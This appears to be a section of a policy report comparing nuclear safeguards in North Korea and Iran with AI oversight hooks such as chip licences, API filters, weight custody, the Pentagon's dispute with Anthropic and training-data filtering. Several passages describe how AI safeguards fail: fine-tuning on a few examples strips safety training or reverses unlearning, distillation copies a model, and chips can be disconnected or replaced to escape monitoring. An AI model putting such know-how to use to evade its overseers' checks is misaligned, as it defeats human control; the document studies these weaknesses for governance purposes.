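Nvidia could not easily have proved its case. A hidden circuit the size of one of Petrie's security blocks would use fewer than one in two million of the transistors in an H100, a chip from the same family. An investigator who found such a circuit would prove that a back door exists, but could also miss it.

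Reber's distinction has also become harder to apply. Nvidia documents Fleet Intelligence openly, so it isn't a secret back door. But once Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to use it, those companies will know about the monitoring without having freely chosen it.

### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the worried customer was the US government. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

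Much of the reasoning came from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's refusal and the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, raising doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Press reports in the court record linked this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

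Hegseth had acted under two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August and struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for its views on AI safety. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record "slim". Government lawyers had argued in her court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department can't evaluate them (Fortune, 2026).

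The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use. The majority held that this definition requires no bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested.

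Anthropic told the US appeals court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". So a promise never to interfere with the installed copy would not have been enough. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

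Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at subversive acts carried out by deception and did not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the majority's reading could turn a law against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

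The ruling establishes that the Pentagon may treat a supplier's influence over its product as a security risk. It is weaker evidence of the size of that risk, because the judges deferred to the department on national security. Earlier in the case, the same court declined to suspend the exclusion, contrasting the department's wartime needs with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority also did not find that Anthropic had ever secretly disabled Claude.

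The ruling may not be final, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

China suspected Nvidia of hiding a control, whereas Anthropic told the Pentagon about its restrictions and still lost the Pentagon's trust. Proof that a product has no secret functions would have answered the Chinese regulator's stated question but would not have ended the American dispute, which was about who decides what the product may do.

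### Open designs, joint inspection and seals

Publishing a monitor's circuit diagrams and code would let both sides look for flaws and hidden functions before they agree to use it. This needn't help cheats much if the design is sound and the keys stay secret. Publication works best for simple devices, because experts could plausibly study every part of a current probe, while a complete AI chip is far too complicated. This favours the narrow-purpose verification hardware that Harack and colleagues propose, or a separate component such as FlexHEG's guarantee processor. But publishing a design doesn't show that the factory followed it.

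For that, the two sides could watch the manufacture together or take finished devices apart. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips with built-in monitors, and its operator has altered 10,000 of them to hide a large training run. If inspectors dismantle 50 chips chosen at random, they will almost certainly come across an altered one:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Destroying 50 chips would cost about $1.9 million at the $37,500 per chip implied by the Russian smuggling case. Sampling protects the operator less well. If a spy has put a transmitter in just one of the 100,000 monitors, examining 50 gives the operator a 0.05% chance of finding it. Sampling would work better against a back door in the design, since every copy would contain it, but the examiners would still have to recognise it.

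In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways of checking chips from design to manufacture and concluded that no single one gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, carried out by neutral organisations, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral inspectors could reassure both sides without giving a manufacturer's secrets to a rival, but they would still need access to the factories. If the Chinese government wanted its own experts to watch TSMC make Nvidia's chips, it would need the consent of both companies, and very likely of the Taiwanese and US governments too.

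The inspectors need protection against changes made after installation. A tamper-proof device would have to withstand everything a state's laboratories could try, for as long as it was in use. A tamper-evident device only has to show damage that the attacker can't repair before the next inspection. It also suits the operator better, because the two sides can open it together, examine it and seal it again, which they couldn't do with a box that can't be opened.

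Inspectors have to check the seals regularly, and the time this takes depends on where the seals are placed. If each check takes ten minutes, a data centre with 100,000 individually sealed chips would need almost 17,000 hours of checks. With one seal on each cabinet of 72 chips, it would need about 230. But technicians would then have to break the seal on all 72 chips to replace one that failed, so inspectors would have more openings to supervise or investigate.

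Together, these measures can meet most of both sides' concerns about a simple monitor. The parties could agree on an open design, build more units than they need, let each side choose some at random to dismantle, and seal the rest in place. The monitor would send signed data that the operator could read as it left the facility. Each side would still have to accept some risk that its experts had missed something.

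An AI model can't be checked in the same way. The Pentagon could ask for a copy of Claude's weights on its own servers, and a seal or a hash would show whether anyone had changed them. That would prevent Anthropic from altering the installed copy, but it wouldn't remove any behaviour the company had already trained into it. Publishing the weights wouldn't explain that behaviour, because nobody can yet read a model's numbers as an engineer reads a circuit diagram. The Pentagon could keep the old version until its testers had examined the new one, but they would have to repeat the work with every update and could test only the situations they had thought of.

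## What happens when cooperation or custody ends?

Open designs, joint inspections and seals help only while both sides keep to the arrangement. North Korea and Iran stopped cooperating with nuclear inspectors, and the IAEA's reports record what the inspectors lost each time. An AI company can monitor its own customers without another state's consent, but this safeguard depends on no one else having a copy of the model.

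### North Korea cuts the seals

North Korea accepted safeguards in 1992, but from 1993 the IAEA could not get the access it needed to check whether the country had declared all its nuclear material. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how this arrangement collapsed. In October 2002 the US government reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The cameras at Yongbyon covered the frozen plutonium facilities and could not have revealed an enrichment plant elsewhere.

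On 12 December, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and said it would otherwise act alone. On 21 December its staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut all the seals at the storage pond, which held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, and disabled the cameras. By 24 December they had done the same at the reprocessing plant, where they could extract plutonium from the rods. North Korea then told the remaining inspectors to leave.

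The equipment gave prompt warning, though it couldn't stop anyone. According to an IAEA account from January 2003, inspectors watched as North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. The inspectors brought home every cut seal and the recordings from 15 cameras, so the IAEA had a record almost up to the last day. Other governments had nearly four years' notice before North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, but they failed to stop the programme.

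Once the seals were gone, the IAEA could no longer verify that North Korea wasn't diverting material. To restore continuity of knowledge, inspectors would have had to put the equipment back and measure the material again, because nobody outside North Korea could say what had happened to it while the cameras were off.

Monitoring resumed in 2007, when the IAEA verified that North Korea had closed the Yongbyon reactor, and inspectors monitored the shutdown until April 2009, according to UN News' *UN nuclear inspectors leave DPR Korea* (2009). After the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea ended all cooperation and told the inspectors that it would restart all its facilities. This time the inspectors removed the seals and switched off the cameras themselves, on 15 April, and left the next day, as the IAEA (2009) reported.

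The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since then, and relies on satellite images and open sources. Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that a new building at Yongbyon could hold up to 28 cascades, groups of connected centrifuges that enrich uranium. AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) adds that the outside of a further extension, begun in mid-September, was finished by late October. Satellite images can show construction week by week, but not how many centrifuges are running inside or how far they are enriching the uranium. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, cited an estimate that North Korea had a few dozen warheads (Euronews, 2026).

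### Iran removes cameras, then loses its inspectors to a war

In Iran, monitoring ended in stages. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments one by one. On 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether. It also stopped applying the additional protocol and no longer told the IAEA about new facilities as soon as it decided to build them.

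That last change removed the basis for safeguards-by-design. Iran has since announced several new reactors, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that the agency has received no early design information for any of them. Without the plans, inspectors can't ask for design features such as a cable route.

In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by announcing that it was removing 27 cameras, which Grossi described as "basically all" the extra equipment from the 2015 agreement (BusinessLIVE, *IAEA warns of 'fatal blow' to nuclear deal as Iran removes cameras*, 2022). About 40 other cameras stayed in place (TRT World, *UN warns of 'fatal blow' to nuclear deal*, 2022). The ones Iran removed had monitored centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage sites. Grossi said Iran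 had three or four weeks to restore at least some of the monitoring before the IAEA lost the ability to reconstruct what had happened, but Iran didn't restore it.

Inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants in June 2025, including Fordow on 10 June and a pilot plant in Natanz on 11 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, but attacks by other countries first interrupted the inspections. A monitoring system can therefore fail even if the host has not yet decided to end it.

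In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, and in November Iran declared that agreement void. Iran still let inspectors visit most of its undamaged sites over the winter. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September.

The IAEA's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, singles out an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says it can't discuss inspections while President Trump threatens further attacks, according to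 the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported.

### What the old records can and can't replace

Because inspectors worked in Iran until the day before the war, governments know roughly how much material inspectors can no longer check. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, and the remaining 8 kg is an estimate. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

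The record is now badly out of date. In July 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026, it had not checked this stock for 17 months. Some of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying.

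If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh and sample the uranium and compare it with the figure from June 2025. Al-Monitor (2025) describes this as a long and difficult task, and bombing may have buried or broken some of the containers. Even a perfect match would not be conclusive, because Iran also had about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5% in June 2025 and could have enriched some of it further in the meantime. Inspectors would therefore have to account for the whole stock.

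Centrifuges are a harder problem because the IAEA has no recent total to compare them with. Iran has not let inspectors into the workshops that make and assemble them since February 2021. If inspectors returned and found 5,000 new centrifuges, they could not tell whether Iran had made 5,000 or 8,000. In *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA says it will not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges. It does not say this about the enriched uranium, for which it calls for urgent action instead. New measurements can fill much of a gap in the record of existing material, but they can't show how much a country made and hid while inspectors were away.

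### How a developer loses its model

An AI developer can lose exclusive control of a model if it publishes the weights, if someone steals them, or if a rival collects enough of the model's answers to train a similar one.

Developers usually publish model weights deliberately. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said rivalled leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that DeepSeek built it despite US restrictions on chip exports. By 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, many adapted from other people's models. Free programs let people run compressed versions of such models on ordinary computers, where no provider sees the requests.

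Removing a published model's safety training is also cheap. The experiment that undid a closed model's safety training needed only ten examples and cost less than $0.20, and the same method worked on an open-weight model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that fine-tuning on a few dozen examples can remove safety training in minutes. Once the weights are public, no provider can refuse to run the fine-tuning or put a filter in front of the altered model.

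The cost of running models has fallen too. The paper quotes a Stanford AI Index estimate that the cost of getting answers as good as GPT-3.5's fell by a factor of more than 280 between November 2022 and October 2024. A small group may be able to afford to run a copy that only a large company could have afforded a few years earlier.

Theft of a file can stay hidden for a long time because the owner still has the original. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had started copying files in May 2022, and Google found out only around the end of 2023. He took documents rather than model weights, but someone could copy weights just as quietly.

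Meta lost control of the weights of its LLaMA model in March 2023, when someone posted them on a public forum about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. This leak was easy to notice because it was public, but a government or company that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to hide the theft.

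Model weights are large files, which gives the developer some chance of catching a thief. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 TB, which would take 33 minutes to copy at 1 GB a second. If the data centre limited all outgoing traffic to 10 MB a second, copying would take more than two days, and staff would have longer to notice. Text answers are small, so such a limit might be tolerable for a chatbot, though not for a service that sends out a lot of video. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

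A rival can also copy much of a model's skill through distillation, which needs only ordinary access. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the answers of OpenAI's models. In the largest case with published numbers, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day at the peak. A busy company might send that many for legitimate reasons, so a simple per-account limit strict enough to slow the copying much would also annoy ordinary customers.

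Banning the accounts stops further copying, but the rival keeps the answers it has already collected and can train a new model on them. The new model has different weights from the original, so comparing files won't identify it as a copy. It may be worse than the original, and the rival needs its own chips to train it. But the rival then decides which filters to use, what to log and whether to publish the model.

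### Why nobody can recall published weights

North Korea let cameras back into Yongbyon after more than four years, and they were still useful because the reactor was in the same place and inspectors could see whether it was running. Plutonium can also be in only one place at a time, so if inspectors find a missing container and reseal it with the plutonium still inside, nobody else has that plutonium.

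A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and whoever has it can make more. To undo a release, the developer would have to get every copy deleted. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model, the developer asks them all to delete it, and each one complies with a probability of 99%. The chance that no copy survives is:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

That is about one in 23,000, and one surviving copy is enough to restore all the others. The calculation assumes that the developer knows who has the model. In practice, people pass copies on and many alter them, so a search for the original file would miss some versions. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to a hosted model in June 2026, the company could do it in one evening, but no order could have had that effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

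The contrast with nuclear material has limits. The cameras that returned in 2007 could not undo the test of 2006, and a state that has learned to build bombs still knows how. Some AI losses are also less serious than they sound. A published model falls behind newer ones, and defenders can study it as freely as attackers. But a model that could help someone make a weapon would still be able to do so years later, when running it would probably cost less.

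*The Open-Weight Paradox* accepts that people can't contain models already in circulation, and proposes moving the monitoring to the hardware. Chips would record training runs through attestation and limit how much computing people could do without attestation. This would make open release easier to supervise, but only on chips with these functions. The paper names older hardware as one of the difficulties.

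### Chips that go silent and chips from other suppliers

The chips in a data centre have to exchange data with one another to train a model, but they don't need the internet, so the owner can disconnect the building and keep training. A location check or usage report that depends on a network connection can therefore fail without reducing the owner's computing power. An API provider that disconnected, however, would lose its customers at once.

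An unattended nuclear monitoring system with its own battery and memory can keep recording if it briefly loses its connection to IAEA headquarters in Vienna, and inspectors can collect the data later. A meter on an AI chip could do the same, provided that the chip's owner eventually lets someone read it.

A chip that needs a licence to keep working, by contrast, stops if nobody renews the licence, even if its user is honest. In the earlier example, a budget of 10²⁰ operations lasted 2.9 days, so if a fire or a cyberattack closed the licensing office for a week, every chip in constant use would stop before the office reopened. A 90-day licence would prevent this, but a developer that had decided to break its promises could then finish the 29-day training run from the same example before its chips needed a new licence.

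Both kinds of function also depend on who makes the chips. Export controls and chip functions are practical now largely because a few companies design and manufacture the best chips, and very few suppliers provide the machines that make them. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the time to take advantage of this concentration is running out. If companies had started work in April 2026, when he wrote, chips with the most important functions would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034, based on the development and rollout times he cites. He expects the concentration in manufacturing to last for about as long as that work would take. After a delay of a few years, the functions could therefore arrive when buyers can already get good chips without them.

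A small outside supply of chips could defeat a limit on training. The run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example used 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted. If another supplier's chips were only a quarter as fast, the same run would need 400,000 of them, a number equal to about 2% of that total. Whoever ran it would also need the electricity and a network that could keep so many chips working together. These obstacles are serious for a private group but less so for a large state.

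Huawei already designs its own AI chips, and restrictions give Chinese buyers a reason to use them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a similar warning from Sastry and colleagues, that people who can't get the best chips have an incentive to find ways to use larger numbers of weaker ones. Monitoring functions could strengthen these incentives. China's suspicion of the H20 shows that even a rumour of a hidden control can turn a government against a foreign chip. Each customer that switches to chips without monitoring functions reduces the share of the world's chips that the functions cover.

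Ansari's argument is a good reason to start the research soon, but a weaker reason to install functions before anyone has tested them. A flaw in a chip's circuits may be impossible to repair after sale and could discredit the whole scheme. Some measures, such as location checks that need only a software update, don't have to wait for new circuits. AI chips also fall behind newer ones within a few years, whereas a reactor built without room for a detector may run for decades. Chips sold today without monitoring will therefore gradually matter less, if the makers of the next generations take part.

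### What each hook depends on

In the table, a "reader" is a person or program that examines what the hook records and can act on it.

| Hook | What must keep holding | Is failure visible? | Does use continue after failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals at a nuclear site | The state's consent to access, power for the cameras, and inspectors to check recordings and seals | Usually, at the next visit or when the data stop. What happens afterwards is not. | Yes |
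| API filters | Sole custody of the weights, working servers, up-to-date classifiers, and legal permission to offer the model | Publication is visible. Theft may not be, and copying through answers can look like ordinary use. | Not if the servers fail. Yes, without filters, if someone else has the weights. |
| Logs and usage monitoring | Custody of the model and the records, a reader, and the right to keep and read customers' data | Often not, because misuse that leaves no record looks the same as no misuse | Yes |
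| Location checks on chips | A secret key that stays inside the chip, a network connection, secure landmarks, investigators, a duty to respond, and suppliers that take part | Silence is visible, but its cause is not. A stolen key may go unnoticed. | Yes |
| Meters and training detectors | A device that the operator can't alter, power, a way to deliver the data, a reader, and a right to inspect. Meters inside chips also need willing suppliers. | A dead device is visible. A deceived one may not be. | Yes |
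| Chip licences that expire | Intact circuits, custody of the key that signs licences, a working authority with the right to refuse renewal, and suppliers that take part | A lapsed licence is visible to the owner. A chip that gets around the check may not be visible to anyone else. | No, unless the owner defeats the check |

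## Are built-in monitoring hooks intrinsic or extrinsic barriers?

Under the IAEA's standard definition, a bracket for an inspector's camera is an intrinsic feature of a nuclear plant, even though it does nothing once the inspectors leave. Other nuclear specialists would call it extrinsic or exclude it from both categories. The classification affects how much credit a designer gets for built-in monitoring in a reactor or an AI system.

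Most monitoring hooks are technical in origin but act as extrinsic barriers, because they don't prevent anything unless people read the results and respond. An expiring chip licence comes closer to an intrinsic barrier, since the chip stops working when the licence expires, even if nobody is watching.

### What the nuclear definitions count

The usual definition comes from a 2002 IAEA report, STR-332, which Zentner quotes. Intrinsic features come from the way engineers design a nuclear energy system, and the report also counts features that "facilitate the implementation" of extrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures result from "States' decisions and undertakings". The camera bracket is intrinsic because of the clause about facilitation.

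The two halves of this definition overlap because every design results from a decision, and some designs help only while the owner keeps making the same decision. In the fuel cycle that South Korea proposed, for example, CANDU reactors would run on used fuel from other reactors, and the plutonium they produced would be less attractive for weapons. This feature is technical, but it depends on the owner's policy, because the owner could legally go back to natural uranium.

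INPRO, the IAEA's project on innovative reactors and fuel cycles, still uses the wording of STR-332. In *Application of INPRO Methodology to Fast Reactors and Associated Fuel Cycles*, Scherer, Bojja and colleagues apply that wording in a way that puts monitoring in both categories. They advise designers to consider "monitoring and surveillance systems to facilitate safeguards" as a feature of the plant, but they also list the application of IAEA safeguards, along with equipment to impede proliferation, among the extrinsic measures. A sensible reading is that providing for a camera is intrinsic and using it is extrinsic. This distinction works for a camera bracket but less well for the CANDU bundle counter, which is part of both the standard reactor and the inspectors' own system.

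The US National Academies defined the terms differently in the glossary of a 2013 report. Intrinsic attributes are inherent to a fuel cycle and usually concern materials and processes, while extrinsic attributes depend on safeguards, operations and "facility details". The report's summary also lists the layout of buildings as an external factor. By this standard, the camera bracket and a wall without a door are both extrinsic.

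This classification makes more sense given that analysts were comparing fuel cycles that countries might use 20 to 30 years later, before anyone had designed the buildings or chosen the sites. They could calculate how quickly the radioactive elements in a fuel would decay, but they couldn't know the piping layout, which the committee mentions as a detail that could make diversion much easier. The committee's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic therefore roughly follows what analysts can know early. It isn't perfectly consistent, since one passage gives reactor design and new operational concepts as examples of intrinsic measures, although the glossary classes operations as extrinsic.

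The narrowest definition comes from a project at US national laboratories that helps companies improve their reactor designs. *Proliferation Resistance Assessment Methodology*, by Chirayath, Chamberlin and colleagues, counts only characteristics that impede the production, extraction or use of weapons-usable material, and states that this differs from the IAEA's definition. Some of the 12 attributes on its draft list concern the reactor, such as how much fissile material it makes each year and how many items a state would have to remove to obtain one significant quantity. Others concern the material, such as its critical mass and the time needed to turn it into metal.

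The list gives no credit for camera brackets or sensors. Its last attribute is whether the plant has features that could enable proliferation, such as refuelling during operation. A CANDU reactor would therefore lose credit for its refuelling machines and gain none for the counters that let inspectors follow the fuel. This omission is useful to an engineer choosing a fuel or a core, because credit for monitoring can't mask a weakness in the reactor itself. But the list would be a poor way to compare two finished plants if inspectors could follow the fuel in only one of them.

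The definitions give these results for the same five items. The sources name only some of the items, and the other entries follow from the sources' wording.

| Item | STR-332 | National Academies | Chirayath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched fuel | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Counted |
| Wall without a door | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Not on the list |
| Camera bracket | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Not on the list |
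| CANDU bundle counter | Probably intrinsic | Extrinsic | Not on the list |
| Inspection agreement | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Excluded |

The definitions classify fuel and treaties the same way but differ on nearly everything that safeguards-by-design adds to a building. Pilat (2009), in *Proliferation Resistance*, accepts this and describes designing for safeguards as an approach that "spans the intrinsic and extrinsic divide".

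Pilat, who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also questions the apparently clear cases. He writes that technical difficulty is "by no means purely intrinsic", because it depends on the adversary. Enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade is far beyond most terrorist groups, but a state with an enrichment plant may find it fairly easy to enrich the same fuel. So it makes little sense to call a barrier strong without specifying the adversary.

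### Screening inside a DNA synthesiser

In 2009 biosecurity researchers applied the idea of proliferation resistance to machines that make DNA. Laboratories could already order long stretches of DNA from specialised companies, some of which checked each order against the genes of dangerous viruses and toxins. The researchers expected better machines to spread to many laboratories, where no supplier would see what people were making. They proposed building the screening software into the machines and called this an intrinsic safeguard.

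A company that checks DNA orders is in much the same position as an AI provider that filters API requests. A DNA synthesiser on a customer's bench is more like an AI chip after sale, because the customer has physical control of it and any check has to be built into the machine.

The proposed screening still depended heavily on institutions. A regulator would decide which sequences to block, and licensed researchers would receive a software update that lifted some restrictions. The machines might work only while connected to the internet, so that others could notice if someone altered the software. Because a connection also exposes a machine to attackers, the researchers suggested building part of the block into a computer chip. The chip, or even the whole machine, might then need replacing when the list of forbidden sequences changed.

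If the regulator closed, a machine that stored its own list of banned sequences would still refuse to make them, but it would make any toxin discovered later. A machine that had to check in with an online service that no longer existed would make nothing. Both machines would still prevent some misuse, whereas a camera bracket without a camera prevents none. Calling both the screening and the bracket intrinsic because they are built in would hide the difference that matters most in a crisis.

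### Three tests instead of one label

The definitions run together three questions that can have different answers:

- Does the feature come from the technical design?
- Does it obstruct misuse, or only reveal it?
- Does it still work if the institution behind it disappears?

STR-332 classifies a barrier by whether it is part of the design. Chirayath and colleagues also consider whether it is an obstacle, so sensors get no credit on their list. The National Academies' glossary comes closest to classifying barriers by whether they depend on institutions, since it separates the properties of a fuel cycle from everything that depends on how people run and inspect it.

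None of these definitions was written for AI, so the four AI rows in the next table and their labels below are this report's own judgements, not established classifications.

| Feature | From the design? | Obstructs or reveals? | Works without the institution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched fuel | Yes | Obstructs, because a bomb needs further enrichment | Yes |
| CANDU bundle counter | Yes | Reveals | No. It may keep counting, but nobody outside the state sees the result. |
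| Camera mount | Yes | Neither by itself. It helps a camera to reveal. | No |
| API-only access | Partly. Software enforces the developer's decision to keep the weights. | Obstructs customers, but not the developer | If the servers close, nobody can use the model. If someone else has the weights, the barrier is gone. |
| Log | Partly. Software writes the records, but the company decides what to keep. | Reveals | No |
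| Location ping | Yes, together with outside servers | Reveals | No |
| Expiring chip licence | Yes | Obstructs | Yes, but the chip also stops doing permitted work |

Logs and location pings, like the bundle counter, are best described as extrinsic barriers with built-in equipment. Their technical parts can be excellent, but someone has to notice the result and have the power to act on it. Detection can also deter misuse, because people who expect to be caught may not try, and the IAEA relies on this effect. But deterrence still depends on an institution to provide a credible response.

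Engineers can also turn a monitor that reveals misuse into one that obstructs it by connecting it to a switch. Anthropic's classifiers score an answer while the model writes it, and the system stops the answer if the score is too high. Petrie's security blocks count operations and then disable part of the chip. Engineers could connect a location check to a lock in the same way. The lock would obstruct a smuggler before an investigator got involved, but it would also disable an honest owner's chips if a cable broke.

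API-only access is harder to classify because the answer depends on the adversary. Zentner separates proliferation resistance, which concerns the state that owns a nuclear facility, from physical protection, which concerns thieves and saboteurs from outside. A developer's control of the weights resembles physical protection against its customers, because it keeps the weights out of their reach. It is no barrier to the developer, which can switch off its own filters or publish the weights. A government that took over the company could do the same.

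Nothing in the weights keeps them on one company's servers, so API-only access is better classed as an extrinsic barrier enforced by software. An extrinsic barrier, like a locked door with a competent guard, may still stop far more people than a weak intrinsic one, but only while someone maintains it.

Of the four AI features, an expiring licence comes closest to being an intrinsic barrier. The circuit that enforces it is part of the chip's design and would still block use if the licensing authority disappeared. But it blocks every kind of use, so a hospital's chips would stop along with a weapons laboratory's when their licences ran out. Low-enriched fuel, by contrast, lets a reactor generate electricity while remaining unsuitable for a bomb, and nobody has to judge what the owner intends.

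While the authority still exists, its officials make the distinction by deciding whose licence to renew. They may decide badly or lack the evidence to decide. The stopping mechanism is therefore intrinsic, but the choice of whom to stop is extrinsic, and a good circuit can't correct poor choices. The DNA machine with its own stored list is closer to low-enriched fuel in this respect, because it can block a toxin and still make harmless DNA.

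### Removing dangerous material from the training data

An AI developer can try to build a similar distinction into the model by filtering out text that would teach a dangerous skill before training. The model should then be worse at the dangerous task and about as good at everything else. Filtering provides no information about how people use the model, so it is not a monitoring hook. It is a good comparison to one because its effect is present in every copy of the weights and needs no provider, log or network connection.

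Leaving text out of the training data differs from training a model to refuse. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, and a customer with the weights can easily remove the refusals. Pilat describes a similar idea from 1946, when the American Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed "denaturing" uranium and plutonium by adding substances that made them unsuitable for bombs. According to the report, the substances could be removed, but this would take a large effort and considerable skill. Pilat objects that most states would have the means to do it. For AI too, the important question is how much effort it takes to reverse the change.

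*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of a large open-weight model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

One can describe this result in ways that sound very different. The share of the test that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the score would have risen 57.5 points above the predecessor's without the removal, and it still rose 48, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain:

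(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

An attacker can also try more than once. If each score were the chance of success on a single attempt, and attempts were independent, two attempts would succeed 96% of the time with the filtered model and 99% without the filtering:

1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

1 − 0.095² ≈ 99%

Attempts are probably not independent, because a model that lacks a particular piece of knowledge may fail the same task every time. Even so, a model that scores 81% is a capable hacking tool, and the result is evidence of a modest barrier.

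Hacking may be an especially hard skill to remove. It draws on programming, networks and operating systems, which a useful model has to be trained on, and a good model can generate an attack from general knowledge. Making a biological weapon depends more on specialised facts, so leaving the relevant documents out of the training data might be more effective.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They used a list of terms and a classifier to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on questions about such threats and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then simulated an attack by training the models on the missing subject, using up to 300 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one). The filtered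 models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training.

Those later methods include "unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge that a model already has. In 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject, and this restored most of the dangerous abilities that one leading unlearning method had suppressed. The knowledge had evidently remained in the weights, which supports the view that leaving text out of the training data is better than trying to suppress the knowledge later.

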